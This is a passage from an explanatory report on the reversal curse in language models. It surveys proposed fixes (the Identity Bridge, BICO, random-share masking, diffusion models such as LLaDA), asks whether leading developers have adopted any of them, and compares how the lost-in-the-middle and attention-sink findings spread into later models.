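- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice"
- "The name of Bob is Bob"

The model was then asked who Bob's wife is. It answered correctly for about half of the couples, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone, and a parent-and-child version had similar results. The rewritten sentences link "Alice's husband" to both the name Bob and a wife, but they don't link "Bob" directly to a wife, so the model has to infer that Bob has the same wife.

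Many of the remaining errors came from a shortcut. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" can teach a model to repeat whichever name follows "the wife of", so that it says Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers to about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. "Daphne Barrington" is probably longer than three tokens, so the method would be unlikely to do well on her.

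Developers probably wouldn't use the Identity Bridge to improve a large model. Anyone who can pick out a fact and write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" could just as easily write "Bob's wife is Alice" and teach the reverse directly. The method is more interesting as evidence about the cause of the curse, because it shows that a model trained only to predict the next token can sometimes infer a reversed fact that never appears in its training data. Berglund and colleagues had looked for such inferences and found none.

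### Filling in missing words

The other approach is to change the training objective, and most of the techniques for this are older than the reversal curse papers. Golovneva and colleagues trace models that fill in missing words back to 2011, and BERT made the idea popular in 2018. In 2019, XLNet was trained to predict words in shuffled orders. In 2022, Bavarian and colleagues rearranged ordinary training text so that a next-token model would learn to fill in a missing middle. None of this work was aimed at the reversal curse, but it meant that developers already had these methods before the 2023 papers. Those papers gave researchers a new reason to try the methods and a test to try them on.

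Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) quickly proposed a fix in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, first released in November 2023. They used the data on invented celebrities that Berglund and colleagues had released. They mainly wanted to explain the curse, and they arrived at the fix by testing their explanation.

The researchers started with GLM, a family of models that can be trained either to predict the next token, like GPT-3, or to fill in a hidden stretch of text using the words on both sides. They finetuned GLM on the same facts in both ways, always with the name first, and then asked for the name given the description. With next-token training, the models with 2 billion and 10 billion weights scored 0%. With fill-in training, they scored 88% and 74%. The models and facts were the same, so this is good evidence that the training objective was responsible for the difference.

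Llama models can only look at earlier words, so Lv and colleagues built a finetuning method called BICO that lets them look in both directions. It works like this:

1. BICO hides 15% of the tokens at random, so the model might see "____ Barrington is the director of 'A ____ Through Time'".
2. The model predicts each hidden token from the visible ones on both sides. Llama has never dealt with words that come later, so BICO treats a word three places ahead as if it were three places behind.
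3. About half of the training steps use normal next-token prediction, because otherwise the model gets worse at writing continuous text.
4. After finetuning, the model goes back to looking only at earlier words, and people can use it in the normal way.

Accuracy on the reversed questions rose from 0% to 68% for the 7-billion-weight Llama and to 72% for the 13-billion version, and forward accuracy did not fall. But BICO hardly helped when the training data gave the description first and the test asked for the description. The correct description became more likely, but the models still rarely produced it. Lv and colleagues could only guess at the reason.

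BICO helped much less on more practical tasks. One test reversed school mathematics problems, giving the model the final answer and asking for one of the original numbers. BICO raised accuracy from 5.3% to 6.5%, a statistically significant gain. In another test, the model learned to translate 100 phrases from Chinese to English and then had to translate them from English to Chinese. It got 69% right with BICO and 63% with ordinary finetuning. If the reversal curse were holding back reasoning in general, BICO should have improved mathematics more, given how well it works on questions about celebrities.

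### Predicting text in any order

Kitouni and colleagues, most of them also at Meta, wanted to explain the curse as one case of a wider problem. Their argument starts from a basic rule of probability. There are two ways to write the chance that a name and a title occur together:

P(name) × P(title | name) = P(title) × P(name | title)

The two sides of the equation are equal for real probabilities, but a language model only estimates them. Next-token training improves its estimates for the left side, because the name comes first in the text, but nothing makes its estimates for the right side agree. Kitouni and colleagues call this disagreement the factorization curse, because a factorization is a way of splitting up the probability of a text. A text with ten tokens has 3,628,800 possible orders, and next-token prediction trains the model on only one of them.

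Reversing the training text word by word doesn't fix the reversal curse, because a correct answer needs the title first and then the name in its normal order, and neither the original nor the reversed text has that order. BERT-style training also fails. It usually hides about 15% of the tokens, so it rarely hides an entire name, and the model can fill in half a name from the other half, as Allen-Zhu and Li noted.

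Kitouni and colleagues tested a fix that hides a random share of each text's tokens during training, anywhere from 0% to 100%. Suppose the name and the title each take up four tokens. With a fixed share of 15%, training hides the whole name and leaves the whole title visible about once in 3,800 times. With a random share, this happens about once in 630 times. That is six times as often but still rare, which may be part of the reason models trained this way take so long to learn reversed facts. Kitouni and colleagues saw backward accuracy keep rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

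In a toy task with pairs of made-up codes, random-share training took backward accuracy from 0% to 100%. It also did well on a task that had defeated reverse training, naming an invented person from their birth date, with 68% against zero for next-token prediction. (There were 10,000 people in this test, compared with 100,000 in Golovneva and colleagues' version, so the results are not directly comparable.)

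The researchers then tested the fix on real text. They built a test called WikiReversal from Wikipedia passages in which one item comes before another, with questions in both directions, and trained small models of 100 million weights on it. The next-token model scored 14% forwards and 4.3% backwards. The random-share model, which used the fix, scored 11% forwards and 7.9% backwards. The fix raised the backwards score by 3.6 points and lowered the forwards score by 3. Most questions that people ask probably run in the direction in which texts usually state the fact, so a developer might not think the gain worth the loss.

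Another of their results could matter more for capabilities. They gave models a puzzle in which several paths lead away from a starting point, and the model had to write out the path to a given end point. Only the first step is hard. During next-token training the model sees the correct earlier steps, so it can get most of the path right by following one link at a time, without looking ahead to the end. Next-token models chose the right path 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and adding reversed text gave 49%. The random-share model scored 100%. Better planning would be far more useful to a developer than better recall of who directed a film. But the puzzle is very small, and the WikiReversal results show how much a gain can shrink outside a toy task.

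### Masked diffusion models

Kitouni and colleagues pointed out that training with a random share of tokens hidden is also a form of diffusion. Diffusion models are best known for generating images. They learn to repair damaged examples and can then produce new ones by starting from pure noise. In a masked diffusion model for text, the damage consists of hidden tokens. The model starts with an answer that is all blanks and predicts every token at once. It then keeps some of its predictions, typically the ones with the highest probability, hides the rest again and repeats until the text is complete.

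The large-scale test of this idea is LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) described in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. They trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens to minimize this loss:

loss = −E[(1/t) × Σ log p(hidden token | visible text)]

Here t is the share of tokens to hide, chosen at random for each text, and the sum runs over the hidden tokens. Dividing by t gives more weight to texts with few hidden tokens, so that they count as much as texts with many. E is the average over texts and over choices of what to hide.

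Nie and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether abilities such as following instructions depend on next-token prediction. Reducing the reversal curse was a side benefit, and they emphasized that they had not designed anything special for it. But they did list poor performance on reversed questions, citing Berglund and colleagues, among the weaknesses of autoregressive models that motivated them to look for an alternative. Their test for it also followed a protocol from Allen-Zhu and Li. They may well have built this kind of model anyway, but the published work on the curse gave them an argument for it.

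The test used 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. Each model was given one line and had to produce either the next line or the one before. LLaDA's scores are from the latest version of the paper; in the first version they were 48.8% and 42.4%.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 51.8% | 45.6% |

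LLaDA does almost as well at giving the previous line of a poem as the next one, while GPT-4o loses more than half of its accuracy when it has to go backwards. LLaDA also beats GPT-4o on previous lines, with roughly 226 correct to 170, even though GPT-4o is a far stronger model overall. But LLaDA isn't better overall at recalling the poems. The gap between its two scores is small partly because it does poorly on next lines, where it is 31 points behind GPT-4o. The models also trained on different data, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often, or in what order, the lines appeared in GPT-4o's training data.

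It is also unclear what a developer would give up by switching to a diffusion model. The first version of *Large Language Diffusion Models* claimed in its abstract that LLaDA outperformed autoregressive models that the team had trained for comparison, but the version on the website of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, claims only comparable performance. An earlier paper from some of the same researchers had estimated that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computing as autoregression to model text equally well. Nie and colleagues argue that this measure is a poor guide to performance on actual tasks. LLaDA also can't use key-value caching, which saves autoregressive models from repeating their calculations on earlier tokens each time they produce a new one. Few developers would accept these drawbacks just to answer more reversed questions, so they would need other reasons to switch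 to diffusion.

### Why does hiding words help?

A model trained to fill in hidden words can use the words on both sides of a gap, but this usual explanation for why such training helps with the reversal curse is incomplete. Training on "____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" teaches the model to find the name when the title is on the right. The question "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is ____" puts the title on the left. The model has never seen the fact in that order, so something it learned from the first order has to carry over to the second.

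*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* sets out to explain what carries over, and does not propose a fix. Its argument is that the two arrangements share some of the storage inside the model. A training step changes the weights slightly to reduce the error on forward text. For a small step of size η, the effect on the error for reversed questions is approximately

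change in reverse error ≈ −η × (∇L_reverse · ∇L_forward)

where L is the error and ∇ again marks a gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and a step that improves forward text also improves answers to reversed questions. The paper proves that this is true for the part of the step that acts on the shared storage. It also proves, under certain assumptions, that the model's attention scores for the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together. (Attention scores determine how much each token draws on each of the others.) Experiments on a one-layer model, on LLaDA and on another diffusion model called Dream showed the patterns that the theory predicts.

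Coda-Forno and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, came to a less hopeful conclusion in April 2026. They too wanted to explain the existing fixes rather than add another. They compared BERT with Google's Gemma 3, which looks only at earlier words. To train Gemma on hidden words, they used a technique from Pan and colleagues that puts a copy with blanks in front of the complete text: "____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'. Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." The model predicts only the second copy. It has already seen the title when it predicts the name, so ordinary next-token prediction now trains the missing direction, from title to name.

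This worked to varying degrees. On invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0%. On comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", BERT scored 60.2% and Gemma 16.7%. Training with next-token prediction alone gave scores close to zero. BERT's success is hard to reconcile with the poor results that Kitouni and colleagues, and Allen-Zhu and Li before them, got from BERT-style training. The tests differed in several ways that could explain the discrepancy. For example, Coda-Forno and colleagues showed the models many of the facts in both orders, to teach them that the relations were reversible.

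The researchers then repeated the training but never hid the first-named item. The models still used the words on both sides to fill in other hidden words, but they never had to predict "Daphne Barrington" from the rest of the sentence. Accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. Using context from both sides is therefore not enough unless the model also has to predict the missing item. Even the Identity Bridge fits this rule, since "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" makes Alice the answer, although it also mentions her in the question.

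To see how the models stored the facts, the team compared their internal activity when they answered a forward question and its reverse. If a model had one record for Barrington and her film, the two patterns should have been similar, but they were far apart. In BERT, a fact and its reverse were about as different as two unrelated facts. Gemma stored facts about the same subject closer together, but a fact was still far from its reverse. The models might still have converted one into the other in some consistent way, so the team trained a simple classifier to tell the step from a fact to its reverse apart from the step to some other fact. The classifier could not distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts in Gemma, and in BERT it confused them mainly with steps to other facts about the same subject.

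The classifier could only detect linear patterns, so it may have missed a more complicated link. The result also conflicts somewhat with the theory of masked diffusion, in which the two directions partly share storage. Both may be right, because Coda-Forno and colleagues did not test LLaDA or Dream, and a training step can improve both directions without merging them into one record.

If the two directions really are separate, these fixes are less valuable than their scores suggest. The model has memorized a second fact for every first one, without learning that if a person directed a film, the film's director is that person. That is much closer to adding training data than to improving the model's reasoning. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest looking for training objectives that tie the two directions together, for instance by penalizing a model when its forward and reverse answers disagree.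 A model trained that way might be able to reverse a fact it had only had to predict in one direction, which neither BERT nor Gemma could do in their tests.

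## Did the fixes reach the most capable models?

Researchers have tested most of the fixes in small models or on small sets of invented facts. A fix could bring powerful AI sooner only if a leading developer used it, and leading developers have published little that would show whether they use any of them.

The best evidence that a fix was used would be a technical report that names the method, or a statement from someone who worked on the model. A jump in reverse recall from one model to the next would also count, but only if more training data could not explain it. That explanation is hard to rule out, because a larger collection of text will contain more facts in both orders.

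A commercial diffusion model would be harder to interpret as evidence. Diffusion training reduces the reversal curse, but the company might have chosen it for other reasons. Only a statement from the company could show that the work on reversal influenced its choice.

### What developers have said about their training

The Chinese company DeepSeek put some of its training text in an unusual order. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights, which anyone can download, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. *DeepSeek V3*, an online primer, reports that the company used fill-in-the-middle training on about one text in ten. This method splits a text into a beginning, a middle and an end, then moves the middle to the back. If the middle happens to finish with "Daphne Barrington", the model reads "is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" before it has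 to predict her name.

In principle, that trains the missing direction, from title to name. But it would rarely happen by chance, because the middle has to end in the few words between the name and the title. If the cuts fall at random in a text of 1,000 tokens, that happens in about one rearrangement in 200. If DeepSeek rearranges one text in ten, it happens in about one text in 2,000. The model would then be trained in the missing direction about five times on a fact that appeared in 10,000 documents. For a fact that appeared in only ten, this would almost certainly never happen, and rare facts are the most likely to need it.

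DeepSeek also had other reasons for using the method. The primer says it was meant to help the model predict missing middles. Notes that reproduce part of the technical report, also titled *DeepSeek V3*, link it to the company's earlier coding model. Programmers often want new code in the middle of a file. The method dates from 2022, before the reversal curse had a name, so DeepSeek would probably have used it even if the reversal curse had never been published.

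Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, has named some of the changes behind its model Kimi K3. According to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*, one change reduces the computation needed to process long inputs, and another lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers. Neither affects the order in which the model learns a fact. Moonshot also mentioned improved "training and data recipes", which could include almost anything. It said these improvements, together with a change to the network's overall design, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as before.

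A fix for the reversal curse would probably have to compete with efficiency gains like this. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) aimed for both. They built a model that stores each sentence as a single unit, citing the reversal curse as one reason, and estimated that an ordinary model of the GPT-2 type would need 33–42% more weights to match it. But they trained it on at most 50 million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 300,000 times as many. A developer would have to pay for much larger experiments to find out whether the gain holds at larger scales.

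### Teaching recent models new facts

Researchers can also test for the curse directly by teaching a recent model invented facts in one order and asking for them in the other. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They wanted to compare what a model can do with facts from its prompt and what it can do with facts from finetuning.

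They used the invented celebrities from 2023. They finetuned one copy of the model on the facts with the name first, and gave another copy the whole training set in its prompt. Then they gave each copy a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right name and three wrong ones. The copy with the facts in its prompt was right nearly every time, but the finetuned copy scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing. It always preferred names that it had learned to produce after a description.

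The researchers then used the model's ability to draw inferences from text in its prompt to improve its training data. They showed it each training sentence and asked what followed from it. One example in their instructions turned "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". They also put the full training set in the prompt and asked for conclusions that linked one document to the others. After finetuning on the original text plus these additions, the model did about as well on reversals as it had with the original text in its prompt.

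This would suit a developer better than training on backwards text, because it produces normal sentences and also improved the model's score on syllogisms, which require combining two facts. But it seems to help only with facts that somebody has expanded in this way. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of invented facts and added inferences for only one of them. On the set without them, the model did no better than after ordinary finetuning.

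Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception to the curse. They built a web of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. After ordinary finetuning on these facts, the model could reverse some of them. Training data that includes "birds include eagles" may also include "eagles have wings", which gives the model another way to connect eagles with birds. Isolated facts about invented celebrities lack these extra connections, so tests that use them may exaggerate how often the curse affects ordinary knowledge.

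Gemini 2.5 Flash still showed the reversal curse on isolated facts. Chaudhry and colleagues finetuned it on facts about celebrities that gave the name first, then allowed it up to sixteen tries at each reversed question. The extra tries did not help. This suggests that Google had not built a general fix into the model, but it doesn't rule out that Google put reversed text into the original training data. Reversed text teaches a model the reverse of only the facts it contains, so the model could still fail on new facts that it later learned in one order.

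### Testing what recent models already know

Researchers have to ask models about real facts to detect a fix in the original training data. People still often cite GPT-4's 2023 scores on celebrities and their parents, as *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) does. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

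Calderon and colleagues, all at Google Research, collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each connecting two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig. A direct question named the thing that came first in the article and asked for the other, and a reverse question did the opposite. They wrote two versions of each question and collected eight answers to each version.

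A model can fail a reverse question because it never learned the fact or because it can't recall it. To tell these apart, the researchers gave each model the article's text up to just before the fact was completed. They counted the fact as stored if the model completed it correctly more than half the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts.

They then measured how well the models recalled facts they had stored. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed completely on newly taught celebrities. This suggests that a good score on real facts can come from seeing them in both orders.

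The 2023 test of GPT-4 and the new test of GPT-5 used different facts and scored them differently, so GPT-5's smaller gap of nine points doesn't measure how much the models improved. The new test also cannot isolate the curse, because Calderon and colleagues knew the order of each fact in only one Wikipedia article, and the same fact may appear the other way round elsewhere in the training data. The 74% may therefore include facts that GPT-5 was trained on in the order the question required.

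All 13 models came from Google or OpenAI, and both companies have since released newer ones. No comparable public results show how well the strongest models of late 2026 recall facts in reverse.

### Answering without a fix

Reverse recall can improve without anyone trying to fix the curse, most simply through training on more text. Common facts are more likely to appear in both orders, and the recent results partly fit this. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of its stored facts from the most popular Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least popular. These figures combine direct and reverse questions, so word order accounts for only part of the difference.

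Developers also add rewritten text to the training data. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. According to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), Moonshot rephrased some of its text to get more training data out of it without overfitting, or memorizing the wording instead of learning something more general. An online primer, *kimi K2*, reports that using ten rephrasings instead of repeating the original text raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, from 23.8% to 28.9%.

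The rewriting model can easily reverse the fact because the sentence is in its prompt. It might turn the Barrington sentence into "'A Journey Through Time' was directed by Daphne Barrington" for variety. If each rewrite had a 20% chance of changing the order, ten rewrites would have an 89% chance of including at least one reversal. The thirty paraphrases in the 2023 experiments did not help because they all kept the same order.

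Large-scale use of rewritten and other synthetic text has become common. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) traces rephrasing from a 2024 experiment with models of about 1.3 billion weights to Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens. The developers of Solar Open, a model that specializes in Korean, generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of good Korean text, and puts the synthetic share at up to 64% in the later phases of training. Some of this text probably states facts in a new order, but the developers produced it for reasons unrelated to the reversal curse.

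A model that can search the web can avoid the problem by looking up "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", which brings a page about her family into its prompt, and reading the answer there. Calderon and colleagues argue that recall from the weights still matters because it is faster and lets a model combine what it knows across contexts. For a single trivia question, though, a user may not notice that the model looked up the answer.

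### Finding Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son

Models that reason step by step before they answer have another way around the curse. Suppose a model has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but only in that order. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it could proceed like this:

1. It guesses that the son is famous and starts listing celebrities.
2. Her surname suggests the actor Michelle Pfeiffer, so it considers that family first. It recalls the name of Michelle Pfeiffer's mother, which does not match.
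3. It tries other actors and recalls each one's mother in the same way.
4. It gets to Tom Cruise, recalls "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and sees that the names match.
5. It answers "Tom Cruise".

The model never gets directly from the mother to the son. It only recalls facts in the order it learned them, so the reversal curse remains even though the answer is right.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) show in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* how much it helps a model to be given possible answers. They finetuned six open-weight chat models on the invented celebrities, then asked them both open questions and questions with four options. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. For open questions, the score is the share of the words in the right answer that appeared in the response.

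| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | the name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | the description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | the description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | the name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

After name-first training, the models could almost never name a person from a description, but they usually picked the right name from a list. After description-first training, they could name the person without help but did little better than guessing when choosing among four names. When Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, they mostly started from a name, and after description-first training a name did not lead them to the right description. One model wrongly recalled that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies"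 and chose him, when the composer was Uriah Hawthorne.

Even if the training order is right, checking many candidates gives the model many chances to make that mistake. Suppose it checks twenty wrong people before Cruise, with a 2% chance each time of wrongly recalling Mary Lee Pfeiffer as the mother. It would have a 67% chance of reaching Cruise without a mistake. If it then recalled his mother 79% of the time, which was GPT-4's success rate for celebrities' parents in 2023, it would be right in about 53% of attempts. This assumes that Cruise is among the candidates, which a less famous son might not be.

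Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to use this method. They first taught it facts about 120 invented people and had it practice producing their names at random, so that any name could come up as a candidate. Another model, given the right answers, then wrote examples of good reasoning. Gemini learned from these examples and then from reinforcement learning, in which it tried many questions and training reinforced the reasoning that led to right answers.

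In one successful attempt to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model considered at least nineteen wrong people, two of them twice. Overall, it did clearly better with reasoning than without, but its accuracy on a single try remained low, and well below its accuracy with the facts in its prompt. It did much better when it could reach the answer through other facts. For example, a model that had read whom Mary Lee Pfeiffer married could go from her to her husband, and from him to their son.

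Reasoning also raised GPT-5's recall of the Wikipedia facts, by 12 points on direct questions and 19 points on reverse ones, which cut the gap between them from nine points to two. Listing candidates may not explain all of this gain, because *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning helps models recall even simple facts that require no intermediate steps. But when a model produces a false fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

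### Why silence is weak evidence

OpenAI and Google do not publish full accounts of how they train their best models, so either could be using one of the fixes without outsiders knowing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company uses one, and that a company using one would say so only 10% of the time. If the company says nothing, the chance falls only to about 18%. If a company using one would disclose it 80% of the time, silence would lower the chance to about 5%.

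Papers by a company's researchers are slightly more informative. In April 2026, Chaudhry and Thiagarajan, both at Google DeepMind, and their former colleague Lampinen described direct reversals as a persistent difficulty and called for work on new architectures and training objectives. Coda-Forno and colleagues, two of them also at Google DeepMind, made a similar suggestion the same month. Both groups would have had less reason to suggest this if Google had already solved the problem in Gemini. But researchers at a large company don't necessarily know everything its training teams do, and they may not be free to publish what they know.

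Outsiders can check more when a developer releases its training data. The data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, includes rewritten text in two collections that together come to almost 13 terabytes. Anyone with enough computing power could search it for facts that appear in only one order in the original text and in both orders after rewriting. Even if they found many, they would have to ask the developers whether the rewriting was meant to fix the reversal curse or only to produce more text.

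## What followed when other weaknesses were published?

We can't trace whether the reversal curse influenced work at the large companies, but some other findings are easier to follow. Developers who release a model's weights also have to reveal its design, and they sometimes cite the papers behind it. For each finding, we can ask what the researchers showed, what fix followed and how soon, whether a named model adopted it, and whether the fix drew on the publication.

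### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models use a long prompt. Each prompt contained one of 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, along with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position.

Models did best when the passage containing the answer came at the beginning or end of the prompt, and worst when it was in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it had only that passage, and 56.1% when it had none. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the middle, its accuracy could be lower than with no passages at all. Versions of the same models that accepted longer prompts were no better at using the information in them.

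Not every model had this weakness. In a second test, models had to look up one random string in a list of up to 300 pairs. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair was in the list, while several other models did worst when it was in the middle.

The paper described a weakness and supplied a test for it, and Liu and colleagues released their code and data to help others improve how models use long inputs. They also tried a simple remedy, putting the question before the documents as well as after them. This made the lookup task almost trivial but barely changed the results on the Wikipedia passages.

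A more serious fix came nine months later. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) suggests that models neglect the middle of a long text because nothing in their training teaches them that important information can be anywhere. The researchers generated questions about a stretch of roughly 128 tokens within a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and others that required two or more such stretches. They trained the open model Mistral-7B on these questions and reported that the resulting model, FILM-7B, largely overcame the problem. They named "lost-in-the-middle" as their target, so this fix clearly drew on the published weakness. But FILM-7B is a small research model, and its success doesn't show whether leading developers trained their own models the same way.

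The weakness had changed by the end of 2024. *HELMET* (2024) reports tests on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, with the answer at six evenly spaced depths. Models generally did best when the answer was near the end and struggled when it was in the middle or earlier. On long inputs, many did better with the answer in the middle than at the start. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) extended the problem to questions that require combining information from several documents.

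More recent results are harder to use, because developers tend to report one score for each input length. *Qwen3-Next*, Alibaba Cloud's post about a model it released in September 2025, compares models on RULER, a long-input benchmark, at lengths of up to 256,000 tokens. A model could score well on this comparison and still do worse when the relevant information is in the middle of the input. Liu and colleagues had asked for stricter evidence, showing that a model is almost as accurate when the information is in the worst position as when it is in the best.

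Developers would probably have worked on this problem anyway, because they had commercial reasons to find it. In 2023 Anthropic was already selling a version of Claude-1.3 that accepted 100,000 tokens, and customers who paste in a long contract notice when the model misses a clause. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which Ivgi and colleagues compared answers placed at the start of the input with answers placed at random positions. The paper by Liu and colleagues gave developers a memorable name for the problem and a finer-grained test for it.

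### Attention sinks

When a transformer processes a token, each of its attention heads (small units that work in parallel in every layer) decides how much to draw on each token so far. The head gives every token a score x and converts the scores into weights with a formula called softmax:

weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / Σ e^(xⱼ)

The weights in an attention head always add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that most of the weight then goes to the first few tokens of the text, whatever they are. They called these tokens attention sinks.

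The sinks explained a practical failure. A program can save memory in a long conversation by keeping only the most recent tokens, but models failed as soon as the first tokens were dropped. Xiao and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better. With only the last 1,024 tokens of a book available, a Llama-2 model had a perplexity of 5,158. With the first four tokens and the last 1,020, it was 5.40. When the researchers replaced those first four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but it hardly mattered which ones.

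The same paper contained the fix, which was to always keep the first four tokens. It needs no retraining, and it let existing models run stably over 4 million tokens, up to 22 times faster than the usual workaround. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an account by one of the researchers, Intel adopted the fix the following month, the Hugging Face software library in December 2023 and Nvidia in January 2024. Researchers still use it with models that process text through a short window, as *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes. Few fixes spread this fast, but this one was unusually easy to try. The gain was also limited, because the model can run for longer but still has no access to anything between the first four tokens and its recent window.

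#### A way to pay no attention

A deeper fix is to train models that have somewhere to put spare attention. Two months before Xiao and colleagues published, the programmer Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, had proposed adding 1 to the bottom of the softmax formula:

weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / (1 + Σ e^(xⱼ))

Suppose an attention head gives each of three tokens a score of −3, meaning that none is relevant. Ordinary softmax still gives each token a third of the attention. With Miller's formula, the three weights add up to 0.13, so the head's output can be close to zero.

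Xiao and colleagues credited Miller and tested his formula on a model with 160 million weights. They compared it with their own idea, which was to start every training text with a special token that the model could learn to use as a sink. When they kept only one initial token and the recent window, perplexity was 18.01 with the special token, 18.49 for an ordinary model and 19.90 with Miller's formula. Miller's formula matched the special token only when they kept several initial tokens.

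In August 2025, OpenAI used a related design in gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models. It replaced the 1 in Miller's formula with e^s, where s is a number that each head learns in training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks" and cites both Miller and Xiao. The MIT HAN Lab account says that OpenAI "explicitly attributes" the design to Xiao and colleagues' work, but "similar to" doesn't support that claim. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the design to Miller instead. The formula is closer to Miller's, but the learned value resembles Xiao and colleagues' special token. OpenAI evidently knew about both, but the citations don't show whether its engineers would have come up with the idea themselves.

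The next step is better documented. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, says the model's design follows that of gpt-oss. It explains that limiting each layer to a short window of text saves a lot of computing but can damage the model, and that the learned sink had made such models substantially better. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, groups the two models' designs together.

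Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, tried the same design and rejected it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that many heads kept using the first token as a sink even when they had a dedicated one, and that the change did not clearly or consistently improve perplexity. The fix was therefore worth adopting in one company's model but not in another's. Developers seldom publish results like this, so adoption looks more automatic than it is.

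#### The gate in Qwen's models

Alibaba's Qwen team instead came to the problem by studying what gates do in attention layers, in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token, so it can reduce the output when that output isn't useful. The team compared more than 30 variants. The table shows four versions of a model with 15 billion weights. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

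| Version | Attention on the first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Gate on each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| The same gate, but it can close only halfway | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |
| Gate at an earlier step | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |

The best gate nearly removed the sink and improved the model, and it added less than 2% to the running time. The gate in the third row, which could close only halfway, left the sink almost untouched but still produced about half of the improvement in perplexity and more than half of the improvement on MMLU. This suggests that the sink had not been holding the model back. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to an effect unrelated to sinks. Without a gate, two consecutive steps in the attention layer amount to one linear operation, and the gate lets the model compute something more complex.

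Removing the sink may matter more for long inputs. At 32,000 tokens, a length the models had trained on, the gated and ungated models scored almost the same on RULER (79.8 and 79.5). When the researchers extended the limit to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suspect, but have not proved, that sinks adapt badly to the extension.

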